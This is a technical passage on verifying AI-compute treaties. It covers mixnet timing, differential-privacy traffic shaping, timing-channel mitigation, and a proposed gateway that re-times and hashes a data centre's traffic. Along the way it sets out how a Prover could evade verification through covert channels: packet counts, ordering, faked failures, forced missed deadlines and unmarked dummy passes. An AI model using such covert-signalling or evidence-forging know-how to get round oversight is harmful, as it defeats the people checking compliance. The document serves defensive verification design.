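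*OptiMix* (Rahimi, 2026) shows the same trade-off in a practical design. Clients prefer relays that are close together, which reduces delay by up to 88% but makes their routes easier to guess. They can then send looped dummies along other routes to hide this preference. Shorter routes would barely help chip reports, since a packet crosses an ocean in a fraction of a second and the schedule may hold a report for an hour.

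Constant-rate reporting handles the trilemma by accepting extra traffic. Every chip transmits in every slot, so both suspects have always transmitted, and no report waits for more than one slot. But the theorem is about who sent a message. The Prover mainly wants to hide when its chips are training, and the total number of reports can still reveal that.

### Random times make silence ambiguous

On an hourly schedule, the Verifier knows within the hour that a report is missing. With Loopix's random sending times, the Verifier loses this certainty. If 1,000 chips each send at random times, averaging one report an hour, there will be about 720,000 gaps between consecutive reports from the same chip in 30 days. Even if nothing is wrong, about 4,900 of these gaps will be longer than five hours, and the longest will probably be about 14 hours.

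To keep false alarms below one a month, the Verifier would have to tolerate about 13 and a half hours of silence from any chip. A Prover that disconnected a chip would gain half a day before the alarm, about as much as with the pool mix. More frequent reports would shorten the wait, but for an alarm after one hour, each chip would have to report about 16 times an hour, which is 16 times as much traffic as a fixed schedule needs for the same alarm.

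Delays at relays have a tail as well. If each report passed through three relays with an average delay of ten minutes each, most would arrive within half an hour. But around 380 of the 720,000 reports would take more than two hours, and the Verifier couldn't tell these from withheld reports. Capping the total delay at two hours would restore a deadline but, as with a pool mix, would let an observer infer more about how old each report could be.

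Random timing stops a cheater from predicting the next report, but this matters little if each report covers the whole interval since the last one. In Loopix, the sender also chooses all the delays, so copying this design would reopen the hidden timing channel that a separate release clock closes.

Loopix accepts these drawbacks because its users come and go. Das, Diaz and colleagues (2024), in *Are continuous stop-and-go mixnets provably secure?*, note that mix networks with provable guarantees have relied on rounds, which are difficult in practice because all the clients and relays must synchronise. The chips in a data centre belong to one owner, run all day and already have accurate clocks, so the reason for choosing random times mostly doesn't apply to them.

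### Test messages that come back

Loopix's relays also send loops to detect an attacker who isolates one message by blocking all the others. Attackers cannot tell a relay's loops from users' messages, so they block the loops as well. When too few loops return, the relay can send more dummies or stop forwarding messages.

Suppose a relay receives 90 other messages and sends ten loops each minute, and holds each message for an average of one minute. It raises an alarm if fewer than half of its loops return. An attacker trying to avoid detection can block only half the traffic, so the target message still mixes with about 45 outside messages and ten loops. The Loopix paper's formula gives the attacker about a 1 in 55 chance of identifying the target. Without loops, the attacker could have blocked all the other messages and identified the target with certainty.

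Test messages can also measure how reliably relays forward packets. *Decentralized Reliability Estimation for Low Latency Mixnets* (2024) traces this idea to proposals for "secret shopper" traffic on Tor. Nym sends test packets around looped routes every 15 minutes and scores its relays by how many packets return. But when a packet is lost, Nym cannot tell which relay dropped it. Cao and Green found that a few dishonest relays could exploit this to lower the scores of honest ones. Nym acknowledged the problem and has begun work on a different monitoring system.

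A Verifier could use test messages to find out whether the Prover's gateway was suppressing reports. The device beside each chip would occasionally send a sealed test that the gateway could not distinguish from a real report. If the gateway dropped 1% of all messages at random, 300 tests would have a 95% chance of detecting this. If it dropped only the messages from one chip, tests from other chips would not detect it, so every chip's device would have to send tests.

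These tests add little to a fixed schedule, because the Verifier can already see when an expected report has not arrived. They are more useful for unscheduled messages, such as an alarm from a broken seal. An honest site might never send a real alarm, so without tests the Verifier would have no evidence that one could get through. The Verifier could recognize a test by a label inside the encrypted message.

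Fault would be harder to establish than on a single machine. If a test disappears, the Verifier may blame the Prover's gateway, and the Prover may blame the cable company or the Verifier's own server. Signed receipts at each handover, like those of Chaum's mix, would show how far the message had travelled. The receipts would have to follow the same fixed timetable as the reports, or they would leak information too.

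### Why a dummy verdict would be false evidence

Eavesdroppers and relays can't tell a Loopix dummy from a real message, but the destination server can read a flag that marks it as a dummy, and discards it. Nym's *Mixnet Mode* similarly says that delays and dummies hide the traffic pattern in transit but don't prevent the destination from learning from the timing and content of what it receives. For chip reports, the destination is the Verifier.

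Removing the flag would hide the real reports from the Verifier too, but it would change what a dummy means. A signed "pass" is a claim that a particular chip stayed within the agreed limits for a particular hour. If the chip sent it only to fill a slot, nobody has checked that claim. In the event-driven example, dummies made up 92% of the month's messages. If they looked like passes, the Verifier would count 663,000 verdicts that weren't based on any check.

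The damage would be greatest during a long violation. On day 23 of the example, a new job started on all 1,000 chips and was still running when the month ended. None of the chips had another event to report, so dummies would have filled the remaining slots with about 180,000 signed passes. If the job was forbidden, the Prover would hold authentic-looking evidence that it had obeyed the rules while it was breaking them.

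Some deliberate noise is compatible with truthful reporting. When Cheu and colleagues add random answers to a count, everyone knows in advance how many to expect and can correct for them. The Verifier then treats the total as an estimate and does not rely on any single answer. The Verifier cannot correct for unmarked dummy passes this way, because their number depends on what the chips are doing, which the Prover wants to hide.

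| What fills the empty slots | What the Verifier learns about timing | Is the message truthful? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned filler from the gateway | When each real report was sent | Yes, because it makes no claim about a chip |
| Signed dummies marked as dummies | When each real report was sent | Yes |
| Signed dummies that look like passes | Nothing | No, because nobody checked |
| A genuine verdict for every interval | Nothing, if all the verdicts are passes | Yes |

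An outside observer sees the same traffic in all four cases. Only the last, constant-rate reporting with a true verdict in every slot, also protects the Prover from the Verifier without false evidence. An idle chip has broken no limit, so it can truthfully send the same "pass" message as a busy chip running a permitted job.

This works only if "pass" means "no forbidden use in this interval". If it meant "a permitted job ran", an idle chip would have to answer differently, revealing that it was idle. The agreement must also have rules that a device can apply before a job is finished. A cap on total training compute works because the device can keep a running total and, every hour, truthfully report that the job is still below the cap. A rule that depended on the finished model would force the device to answer "undecided" for weeks, which would reveal to the Verifier that a job was in progress.

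Chips without power are harder to cover. A device with its own power supply could observe that a chip was switched off and truthfully send the usual "pass". If the device also lost power, it would send no report, and the gateway could not honestly invent one. The gateway could still send unsigned filler to hide the outage from anyone watching the cable, but the Verifier would record a gap that the Prover had to explain. The Prover could declare chips in long-term storage out of service and let inspectors seal them, which would disclose something about its hardware stock but nothing about its workloads.

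## Schedules with a leakage budget: private database updates and traffic shaping

Sending a genuine verdict in every slot hides when a job began, but not all traffic from a data centre fits into equal slots. Failure logs are bulky, and an early agreement might have to use event-driven reports because the hardware cannot do better. Computer scientists have developed methods for irregular traffic that let a little information leak in exchange for less filler or shorter waits. The maximum leakage is known in advance, and an agreement could adopt that figure as its leakage budget.

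### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much an output can reveal about one item in the data behind it. Take two sets of data, D and D′, that differ only in that item. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs O,

Pr[ M(D) ∈ O ] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ O ]

The smaller ε is, the less an observer can learn. Cheu and colleagues' noisy count satisfies a looser version, which adds a small δ to the right-hand side to allow for a slight chance of failure.

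Suppose a site produced either 10 or 11 reports in the past hour, and an observer considers the two equally likely. The site adds random noise to the number of reports to decide how many messages to send. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, in which each step away from zero is less likely by a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>. If ε is 0.5 and the observer counts 12 messages, the noise was either +2 or +1, and +1 is e<sup>0.5</sup>, or 1.65, times as likely. The observer is then 62% sure that there were 11 reports, and no other count could make the observer more certain. With ε = 5, the observer would be 99.3% sure.

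The average size of the noise, ignoring its sign, is the change it has to hide divided by ε, which comes to two messages here. Halving ε or doubling the change doubles this average.

### Hiding when records reach a database

*DP-Sync* (Wang, Bater and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to protect an encrypted database on someone else's server. Its example is a building whose sensors upload a record whenever they detect someone. One person enters at 7:00, and the server's administrator sees three uploads ten seconds apart. Only the third floor has three sensors a ten-second walk apart, so the administrator knows where the person went without decrypting anything.

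The owner of the data could upload every record at once, which hides nothing, or stop uploading, which makes the database useless. A third option, constant-rate reporting, means uploading a record or a dummy every minute, which fills the database with dummies. DP-Sync offers two compromises. The first, DP-Timer, works as follows:

1. New records wait in a queue on the owner's side.
2. Every T minutes, the owner counts the records that have arrived since the last upload and adds Laplace noise to the count.
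3. The owner uploads that many records, oldest first, and makes up any shortfall with dummies. If the noisy count is zero or less, the owner uploads nothing.
4. At longer intervals, the owner also flushes a fixed number of records from the queue, again adding dummies if there are too few.

The flush is necessary because negative noise leaves some records unsent. After k uploads, the backlog stays below (2/ε)√(k log(1/β)) records with probability 1 − β, not counting records that have arrived since the last upload. With ε = 0.5 and an upload every half-hour for 30 days, the backlog has a 95% chance of being below about 263 records. Each flush has a fixed time and size, so it reveals nothing about the data.

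The second strategy, DP-ANT, uploads when roughly θ records are waiting. Uploading at exactly θ would reveal that the last of those records had just arrived. The owner therefore adds noise to both the count and the threshold, and compares the two every minute. When the noisy count reaches the noisy threshold, the owner uploads a noisy number of records and draws a new threshold. DP-ANT uses half of ε to hide when uploads happen and half to hide their size.

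Wang and colleagues tested both strategies on New York taxi trips from June 2020, with 18,429 yellow-cab and 21,300 green-taxi records over 43,200 minutes. They set ε to 0.5, T to 30 minutes and θ to 15 records, and flushed 15 records every 2,000 minutes. The table gives the results for one query, which counted yellow-cab pickups by location in the encrypted database ObliDB.

| Upload strategy | Average error, in records | Largest error | Overhead | Query time (immediate = 1) |
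|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Every minute | 0 | 0 | 134% | 2.48 |
| DP-Timer | 9.25 | 44 | 5% | 1.06 |
| DP-ANT | 2.25 | 8 | 12% | 1.21 |

The paper's text gives a maximum of 6% extra data, but its detailed results show 12% for DP-ANT. The savings were larger for a query that matched trips from the two fleets, because the work for such a query grows with the square of the amount of data. That query took 5.7 times as long with uploads every minute as with DP-Timer.

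The errors come from real records still waiting in the queue. Dummies do not affect the answers, because the database leaves them out. But the server must not see which records a query uses, or it could identify the dummies. A Verifier could also reveal which reports are dummies by acknowledging only the real ones.

In a chip agreement, an outside observer takes the role of DP-Sync's server, and the Verifier takes the role of its analyst, who can read the real records. The noise therefore protects the Prover mainly from outsiders.

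### One report, one job or a whole training run

Protecting one record guarantees little privacy for an activity that produces many. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (2024) traces the study of continuing data streams to Dwork, Naor, Pitassi and Rothblum, whose "event-level" privacy protects a single record. "User-level" privacy protects everything one person contributes, and *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2021) describes it as the more stringent of the two. For chips, a single start report is an event, while a training run resembles a user because it produces many reports.

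DP-Sync protects single events. Wang and colleagues warn that if someone contributes l related records, the observer's odds may change by a factor of up to e<sup>l×ε</sup>. In the event-driven example with 1,000 chips, an eight-chip job sends 16 reports, so at ε = 0.5 the limit is e<sup>8</sup>, or about 3,000. The 800-chip run sent 3,200 reports, counting its stop and restart, so its limit is e<sup>1,600</sup>, which is too large to provide any protection.

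The noise could be larger. The next table shows what it would take to give each kind of activity a total ε of 0.5 with hourly batches. To keep real reports from waiting, the gateway adds a fixed margin of dummies to every batch, equal to ten times the average size of the noise. The noise would exceed this margin, and could delay real reports, in only about one batch in 44,000. In that case the gateway sends all the real reports anyway, which adds a small δ to the privacy guarantee.

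| What the noise hides | Reports it produces | Average size of the noise | Dummies per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| An eight-chip job | 16 | 32 | 320 |
| The 800-chip run | 3,200 | 6,400 | 64,000 |
| Everything, by constant-rate reporting | Any number | None | 921 |

The noisy method needs fewer dummy reports than constant-rate reporting only for jobs on about 23 chips or fewer. For larger jobs, constant-rate reporting needs fewer, and it also hides the timing completely from an outside observer. Noise could save this site at most about one gigabyte a month.

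Small noise also leaves long-term trends visible. With noise that averages two messages, an observer could add up a week of hourly batches, subtract the known margin and estimate the number of real reports to within about 100. The fall in the example's fourth week would still be clear.

### Spending the budget over months

Suppose an agreement requires the site to publish a noisy count of busy chips every hour. Noise averaging 800 chips in magnitude gives ε = 0.01 for the presence of an eight-chip job in one hourly count. A one-hour job affects only one count, so its total ε is 0.01 even if the site publishes for years. A longer job uses more of the budget with each hour it runs.

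| Length of the eight-chip job | Counts it affects | Total ε by simple addition | Total ε by tighter accounting | Largest change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 times |
| One day | 24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.27 times |
| 21 days | 504 | 5.04 | 1.23 | 3.4 times |
| One year | 8,760 | 87.6 | 5.8 | About 330 times |

The tighter figures come from a standard theorem that allows a one-in-a-million chance of failure. They grow more slowly because independent noise partly cancels out, so the counts in a long series are unlikely to all leak the maximum.

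An 800-chip run would use 100 times as much of the leakage budget per hour, and averaging a day's counts would expose it. A Verifier might like noise that hides small jobs and reveals large ones, but a Prover that wants to keep large but permitted runs secret would not.

The agreement would also need a rule for what happens when the budget runs out. Stopping the reports would leave the Verifier with no evidence, so the site would have to keep sending messages that do not depend on its workload. Renewing the budget every month would not solve this, because a three-month run would draw on three budgets.

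*Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2026) distinguishes privacy for a stream of events fixed in advance (oblivious) from privacy when an adversary chooses later events after seeing earlier outputs (adaptive). An outside observer who rented some of the site's chips could choose events this way by starting jobs and watching how the published numbers changed. A treaty should therefore require the adaptive guarantee.

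### Keeping noise away from the verdict

Random noise that hides a permitted run can also hide a forbidden one. Suppose a cap allows 500,000 chip-hours and a site has used 450,000. If the device added noise with an average magnitude of 50,000 chip-hours before comparing the total with the cap, it would wrongly report a violation 18% of the time. A site that had used 550,000 would wrongly pass just as often. The device should compare the exact total with the cap, sign the verdict, and add noise only to any figure it publishes with the verdict.

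The number of messages also needs care, because negative noise can hold back a real report. As with a pool mix, the Prover could then blame an unlucky draw for a late failure report. The margin of dummies in the earlier table removes most of that excuse. The gateway could also generate its noise from a secret seed shared with the Verifier, so that the Verifier could check every batch. The Prover would lose no privacy, since the Verifier can already count the real reports.

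### NetShaper

*NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) applies differential privacy to link padding for ordinary network traffic. A gateway at the edge of a private network holds outgoing data in a queue. At fixed intervals it measures the queue's length, adds random noise drawn from a bell curve and sends that many bytes, adding dummy bytes if the queue is too short.

NetShaper is designed to make two streams hard to tell apart if they differ by no more than Δ bytes within any window of length W. The variance of the noise at each measurement is

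σ² = (2Δ²/ε²) · ln(1.25/δ)

Because the two streams may differ in every window, this definition covers continuing activity as well as single events. But these differences could build up in the queue, so the gateway discards any data that has waited longer than W.

The team tested the system on 40 five-minute videos. Without shaping, its best classifier identified 99% of them from their traffic. Constant-rate traffic reduced this to 2.5%, no better than guessing. NetShaper defeated the classifier with little noise, at ε up to about 1,000. Sabzi and colleagues acknowledge that even 200 is too large for a meaningful theoretical guarantee, since e<sup>200</sup> is about 10<sup>87</sup>. Achieving ε = 1 over four measurements required noise with a standard deviation of 18 megabytes, compared with less than 0.3 megabytes for ε = 200.

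For a treaty, the theoretical guarantee matters more than the failure of today's classifiers, but it weakens with time. With ε = 1 for every five seconds, the total ε reached 8.92 for a five-minute video and 38.8 for an hour. For long streams, the total grows nearly in proportion to duration, although the paper describes it as growing with the square root. The same kind of accounting gives roughly 7,000 for a 21-day stream.

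NetShaper's performance overhead was moderate. Small web requests took about 30 milliseconds on average with an interval of 10 milliseconds, and 77 milliseconds with an interval of 100. The gateway could use about 88% of a ten-gigabit link. The same noise protects everyone who shares the gateway, so the overhead per user falls as the number of users rises. It was about a thousandth of the overhead of a constant-rate link with enough capacity for 1,000 users at their busiest.

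Most of that saving would disappear for routine chip reports, because their traffic has no peaks. NetShaper is better suited to failure logs and software updates, which are large and rare. Even for these, the gateway would have to keep old data, because a discarded verdict would look the same as one the Prover had withheld. The prototype allows a fixed 6 milliseconds to prepare each batch and 1 millisecond to queue it, and the guarantee fails if the work takes longer. A chip gateway would need hardware that always meets such a deadline.

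### Schedules that change only after a miss

DP-Sync and NetShaper hide the amount of traffic, while *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) limits what an observer can learn from when outputs appear. A "mitigator" sits between a system and the outside world and holds each output until a predicted time. If an output isn't ready by then, an observer can see that the prediction was wrong, and the mitigator switches to a slower schedule. The timing reveals nothing new while the predictions hold, so the leak depends mainly on the number of wrong predictions.

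Suppose a device beside a chip usually checks an hour's activity in less than a minute, but sometimes needs up to 32 minutes. At first the mitigator releases every verdict one minute after the hour. Each time a verdict isn't ready by then, the mitigator doubles the delay for later reports, up to 32 minutes, and never shortens it. The delay can therefore change only five times, however long the scheme runs. In a year of 8,760 reports, an observer learns at most when each change happened, which is 5 × log<sub>2</sub>(8,761), or about 66 bits. If the device sent each verdict as soon as it was ready, to the nearest minute, the timing could carry five bits per report, or 43,800 bits a year.

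Waiting 32 minutes from the start would leak nothing, and the extra delay might be acceptable with hourly reports. Prediction is more useful when nobody knows how long the slowest check will take.

Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, extend the method to servers that answer requests. The mitigator can use public information, such as the type of request and its arrival time, to make better predictions. Each type starts with l tokens and loses one whenever it misses a prediction. While it has tokens left, its misses slow only its own schedule. After that, its predictions take account of misses by every type. For M requests of R types, none taking longer than T<sub>w</sub> seconds, the leak in bits is at most

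log<sub>2</sub>(M + 1) × [ (R − 1)(l + 1) + log<sub>2</sub>(T<sub>w</sub> + 1) + 1 ]

With 100,000 requests, seven types, five tokens and a limit of 300 seconds, this gives about 750 bits. Zhang and colleagues report a leak below 850 bits and about 30% more delay for that test. Reducing the number of types to two lowered the bound on the leak but made pages take almost three times as long to load. In *Suppressing the Oblivious RAM Timing Channel*, Fletcher, Ren and colleagues explore a similar trade-off between leakage and speed inside a secure processor. Such a processor is closer to the hardware a chip agreement would use.

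A small total leak can still include the fact the Prover most wants to hide. In *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*, Wei, Harris and colleagues measured how long 200 popular websites took to load in the Chrome browser. Without protection, an attacker's three best guesses included the right site 69.8% of the time. Predictive mitigation reduced the average to 10.7%, but the attacker still recognised close to 9% of the sites with more than 90% accuracy. Sites with loading times near a point where the prediction doubled were especially exposed, and some were easier to recognise than without the defence.

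Wei and colleagues padded each page load separately, so every visit gave the attacker a new clue. A chip's mitigator that kept its slower schedule would give fewer clues. But the biggest training run may well produce the longest log, which would make it the most likely cause of a miss. If the release time moved from one minute past the hour to two minutes past just after the new job started on day 23 of the example, those few bits would help reveal the start of the project. A leakage budget for chips therefore needs to limit how much can leak about any one job, as well as the yearly total.

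The mitigator also should not control how often chips report. If every miss doubled the reporting interval, a Prover could deliberately miss five deadlines and turn hourly reports into reports every 32 hours. The interval has to stay fixed, and only the time allowed for checking can adapt.

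## A 2026 design for re-timing traffic at an AI data centre

A schedule needs hardware to enforce it, and two rival states may never find a processor they both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to enforce a schedule without one. A Secure Gateway Device would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, hold all the traffic briefly and release it on a fixed schedule. It would also give the Verifier a record of the traffic that the Prover could not alter later and the Verifier could not read. The device exists only as a design, but the team designed it specifically for checking AI agreements.

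The gateway has to prevent two kinds of leak. A Prover that ran a forbidden job might send the results out hidden in traffic that looked ordinary. The Verifier's equipment is a risk to the Prover, because it handles the site's unencrypted data and could pass on more than the agreed record. The design has a separate re-timing stage for each leak.

### At the edge of the site

Baker and colleagues had already proposed network taps on the communications of every AI chip or server in a cluster, to log random samples of the data going in and out. They expected that tapping a chip's links to its memory or to neighbouring chips would be very difficult, and warned that taps further out would capture less. Cankaya and colleagues accept that loss and tap only the links between the site and the outside world. Because there are far fewer of these links, an operator could add gateways to an existing site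 with 100,000 chips or more.

Traffic usually reaches a data centre encrypted, and a machine near the entrance decrypts it before sending it to the chips. The gateway would sit just behind that machine, where the data is readable. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the site, the gateway records the encrypted data, and the Prover keeps the keys for later checks.

In this position, the gateway carries none of the traffic between chips, which makes up most of the communication in a large training run, so it cannot show directly that a forbidden job is running. It is meant to keep the job's results inside the site. To detect the job itself, the Verifier would need other evidence, such as data from taps on internal links or chip-level reports. The published estimates also assume the site mainly runs finished language models for outside customers.

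### A record the Verifier cannot read

The record consists of cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same hash or work backwards from a hash to the data. The gateway hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover stores the contents.

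The Verifier can later pick any hash and challenge the Prover to produce the data behind it. The data goes into a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the result gives the same hash, without showing the data to the Verifier. If a fraction p of the records are false, k random challenges will expose at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random challenges in total have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handles. Random challenges also don't reveal what has drawn the Verifier's attention, whereas each request to an on-request seismic station does.

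For a site with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the Prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of data a year. This would fill some 45,000 hard drives and cost around €22.5 million, which they put at below 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately high, since it assumes that every token is wrapped in its own 200-byte message and that nothing is compressed.

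### Stopping the Prover from signalling out

Challenges can test a packet's contents but not everything about how it was sent, so the gateway also uses an "active warden". This device intercepts traffic, rewrites whatever the sender could have chosen freely, and sends it on. The idea goes back to Gustavus Simmons, who found the hidden channel in the missile-counting plan.

The warden begins with the packet's header, which holds delivery information. Some header fields, such as port numbers and a connection's starting sequence number, can take many values. The warden cannot make them all predictable, because an attacker could then hijack connections. But if one side supplied random values, it could hide a message in them.

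The two sides therefore produce the values jointly, using a coin-flip protocol. Each side's device picks a random number and sends the other a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it. Both devices then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If one device picked 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number. The devices prepare these values in bulk, so no packet has to wait for one. The same method could produce the filler for chip reports.

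The warden then puts every packet in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule, at the full speed of the link. This removes any pattern in the gaps between packets, provided the warden's clock is free of the small timing errors that revealed the load on Fu's padded link. Buffering adds 10 to 100 milliseconds of delay, which a chatbot's users would barely notice.

A fixed schedule still leaves the number of packets in each window. Cankaya and colleagues take a window of 10 milliseconds on a link of 100 gigabits a second:

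100 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second × 0.01 seconds = 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or 125 million bytes

125 million bytes ÷ 200 bytes per packet = 625,000 packets

If the Prover could set the count to anything from zero to 625,000, each window could carry log<sub>2</sub>(625,001), or about 19 bits. At 100 windows a second, that is roughly 1,900 bits a second, or 21 megabytes a day. The order in which packets from different connections leave could carry much more, because the Prover controls all the connections at once. Most earlier research on hidden timing channels considered a single connection, where this problem doesn't arise.

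The remedy is to give each connection a set number of packets in every window and have the warden put the connections in a set order. An open connection then produces the same stream whatever the Prover does, which is constant-rate reporting applied to ordinary traffic.

The design has the usual drawback that the warden must send filler whenever a connection has nothing to send. The paper assumes that a model takes about 30 milliseconds to produce each token. If a connection had one slot every 10 milliseconds and each token took up one slot, two in every three slots would hold filler.

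The times when connections open and close can still carry some information. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to be far less than before, but give no figure. Chip reports would largely avoid the problem, since they continue after a job ends.

### What apparent failures could carry

The Prover also controls when a machine appears to break down, and from outside, a fault looks the same as a deliberate interruption. To estimate how much this could reveal, Cankaya and colleagues start from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, in which 16,384 GPUs suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a site with 200,000 GPUs, which runs for 4.8 million GPU-hours a day, should have about 96 failures a day.

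If each failure cuts off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the point of interruption can carry at most log<sub>2</sub>(8,000), or about 13 bits. The 96 failures in a day can then carry at most about 1,250 bits, which the paper rounds to 1 kilobit. The unrounded figure adds up to about 57 kilobytes a year, which is too little to move a large AI model but enough for short messages about a secret project.

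The estimate is rough because the failure rate comes from a training run, and the team found no comparable figures for GPUs that answer users. It also assumes that the Prover keeps to the normal rate. A Prover that faked more failures could send more, so the Verifier would have to watch the recorded traffic for an unusual number of failures. The warden could also add false failures that look the same from outside, though this would presumably cut short some customers' answers.

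At the same rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, the example data centre with 1,000 chips would have about 14 failures a month. If each failure stopped a chip from reporting, and every missing report counted as a breach of the agreement, an honest site would be in breach about every two days. Any limit on unexplained failures would have to allow for at least this rate.

Cankaya and colleagues do not try to eliminate the last few bits because they think it is probably futile. They argue that the results of almost any useful computation are too large for such a slow channel. The remaining danger is a hidden job whose result fits in a short message, and the gateway cannot rule that out without separate checks on how the site uses its chips.

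### Stopping the Verifier's equipment from learning too much

The hash processor works on the Verifier's behalf and can read the Prover's data. Even if it sent only correct hashes, it could hide secrets in their timing or in small variations of the light in the fibre. The design therefore puts a second re-timing device, the "timing warden", between the hash processor and the Verifier. The Prover controls this device, which receives each hash and sends it on at a time it sets itself, removing any pattern the processor added.

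The Verifier now has the opposite worry, that the Prover's warden might change or withhold hashes. The design addresses both worries with an optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre into two identical copies. Cankaya and colleagues combine it with optical isolators, which let light travel in only one direction. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya explains that each side watches what goes into a processor and what comes out, instead of trusting the processor to work correctly.

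One splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything the hash processor sends. The Prover has the original data, so it can calculate the same hashes and confirm that the processor has sent nothing else. Another splitter, after the timing warden, returns a copy to the hash processor, which can confirm that its hashes went out unchanged. The isolators prevent either side from using its copy to interfere with the other's.

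| Device | Who relies on it | What it prevents | How the two sides check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active warden | Verifier | Signals in the headers, order and timing of the site's traffic | Both watch its output through splitters |
| Coin-flip devices | Each side has its own | Either side choosing the random values | Each must commit before it sees the other's number |
| Hash processor | Verifier | Changes to the record after the event | The Prover recalculates every hash |
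| Timing warden | Prover | Signals in the timing or light of the hashes | The hash processor compares what it sent with what came out |

If the hash processor found a mismatch, it could tell the Verifier only through the Prover's warden. Signing its messages would help. In a follow-up working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the Verifier receives signed hashes, so it could detect an altered one. With a fixed schedule, it would also notice a missing one. As with chip reports, each message should have only one valid signature.

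Earlier designs needed at least one device that both sides trusted, such as the computer behind the Mayak barrier. Cankaya and colleagues doubt that rival states could ever trust such a device. They cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single check on a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. With the gateway, both sides have to inspect only the splitters, isolators and fibres, which contain no software. The Prover could likewise control a release clock for chip reports, while splitters let the Verifier confirm that the clock has released every report on time and unchanged.

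### What the hashes themselves reveal

The Verifier can still learn something about the data from correct hashes sent on schedule. It can guess what a packet contains, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. A language model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so if a packet held only one token in a standard wrapper, the Verifier could identify the token by looking up the packet's hash in a list of about 200,000.

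Longer messages are harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues assume an attacker with one specialised chip that calculates 200 trillion hashes a second, the speed of Bitcoin-mining hardware. In a month it could try about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> guesses, enough to cover any sequence of three tokens. Real text is more predictable, and if only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, the same number of guesses covers almost seven tokens. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together. If the packets include unpredictable details such as exact timestamps, these would also protect the contents.

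Anyone hashing a chip's verdict to hide it would have to add a long random string first, as in Chaum's mix, and keep that string secret from the Verifier. A string from the coin-flip protocol would not work, because both sides know the result.

The number of hashes can also show how busy the site is. The design allows one hash to cover a single packet, a group of packets or a period of time. With one hash for every 150 packets, a full 100-gigabit link carrying 200-byte packets would produce about 417,000 hashes a second, and a half-full link would produce half as many. The Verifier could follow the site's workload from hour to hour without reading the traffic. The timing warden would not prevent this unless it also sent dummies, which would be false entries in the record.

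Hashing the traffic once every 10 milliseconds would solve the problem, because the link would produce 100 hashes a second whether it was busy or idle. Each period's data would need a secret random value mixed in, or the Verifier would soon recognise the hash of an empty period. But a challenge would then cover everything sent in the period, up to 625,000 packets. At one token per packet and 2,000 tokens a second, a single GPU would take about five minutes to reproduce them, compared with less than a tenth of a second for 150 packets. A Prover that wanted to hide its workload from the Verifier would probably accept the extra computing time.

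### Physical monitoring and other limits

The design works only if every signal entering or leaving the site passes through a gateway. Signals could bypass it through radio, power lines or heat, and Cankaya and colleagues leave these routes to guards, inspectors and other equipment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that a guarded site could limit such leakage to a few kilobits a second, with equipment costing less than 1% of the cluster's price. That estimate comes from a three-week survey of existing research, and nobody has tested the complete set of defences.

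Even one kilobit a second is 86 million bits a day, about 70,000 times the estimate for apparent failures and about half of what the packet counts could carry before the warden fixed them. So reducing the failure channel further would achieve little until the physical defences were much tighter.

More information can leak through the answers that the site's AI models produce, because inspectors cannot yet always reproduce those answers exactly. Cankaya and colleagues expect this channel to outweigh every other remaining one by orders of magnitude. The design also does not restrict hidden messages sent into the site, since customers can write whatever they like in their requests, and it does not address chips at a site the Verifier doesn't know about.

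### Tests since the design appeared

Cankaya and colleagues ran the gateway only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits a second, while a single 100-gigabit link is some 2,500 times faster. They argue that the individual parts already work at high speed, because stock exchanges use similar taps to record trades and other researchers have built wardens that rewrite traffic at 100 gigabits a second. They expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

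Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has since tested the hashing step. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a server with a 32-core processor that received traffic over a 400-gigabit link and hashed each packet. The two fastest methods kept up with the link when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, but no method did when they were 512 bytes or less. The gateway's packets, assumed to be 200 bytes, fall in this difficult range, although its link is only a quarter as fast. Putting ten tokens in each message, as a defence against guessing, would also help because the packets would be larger and fewer.

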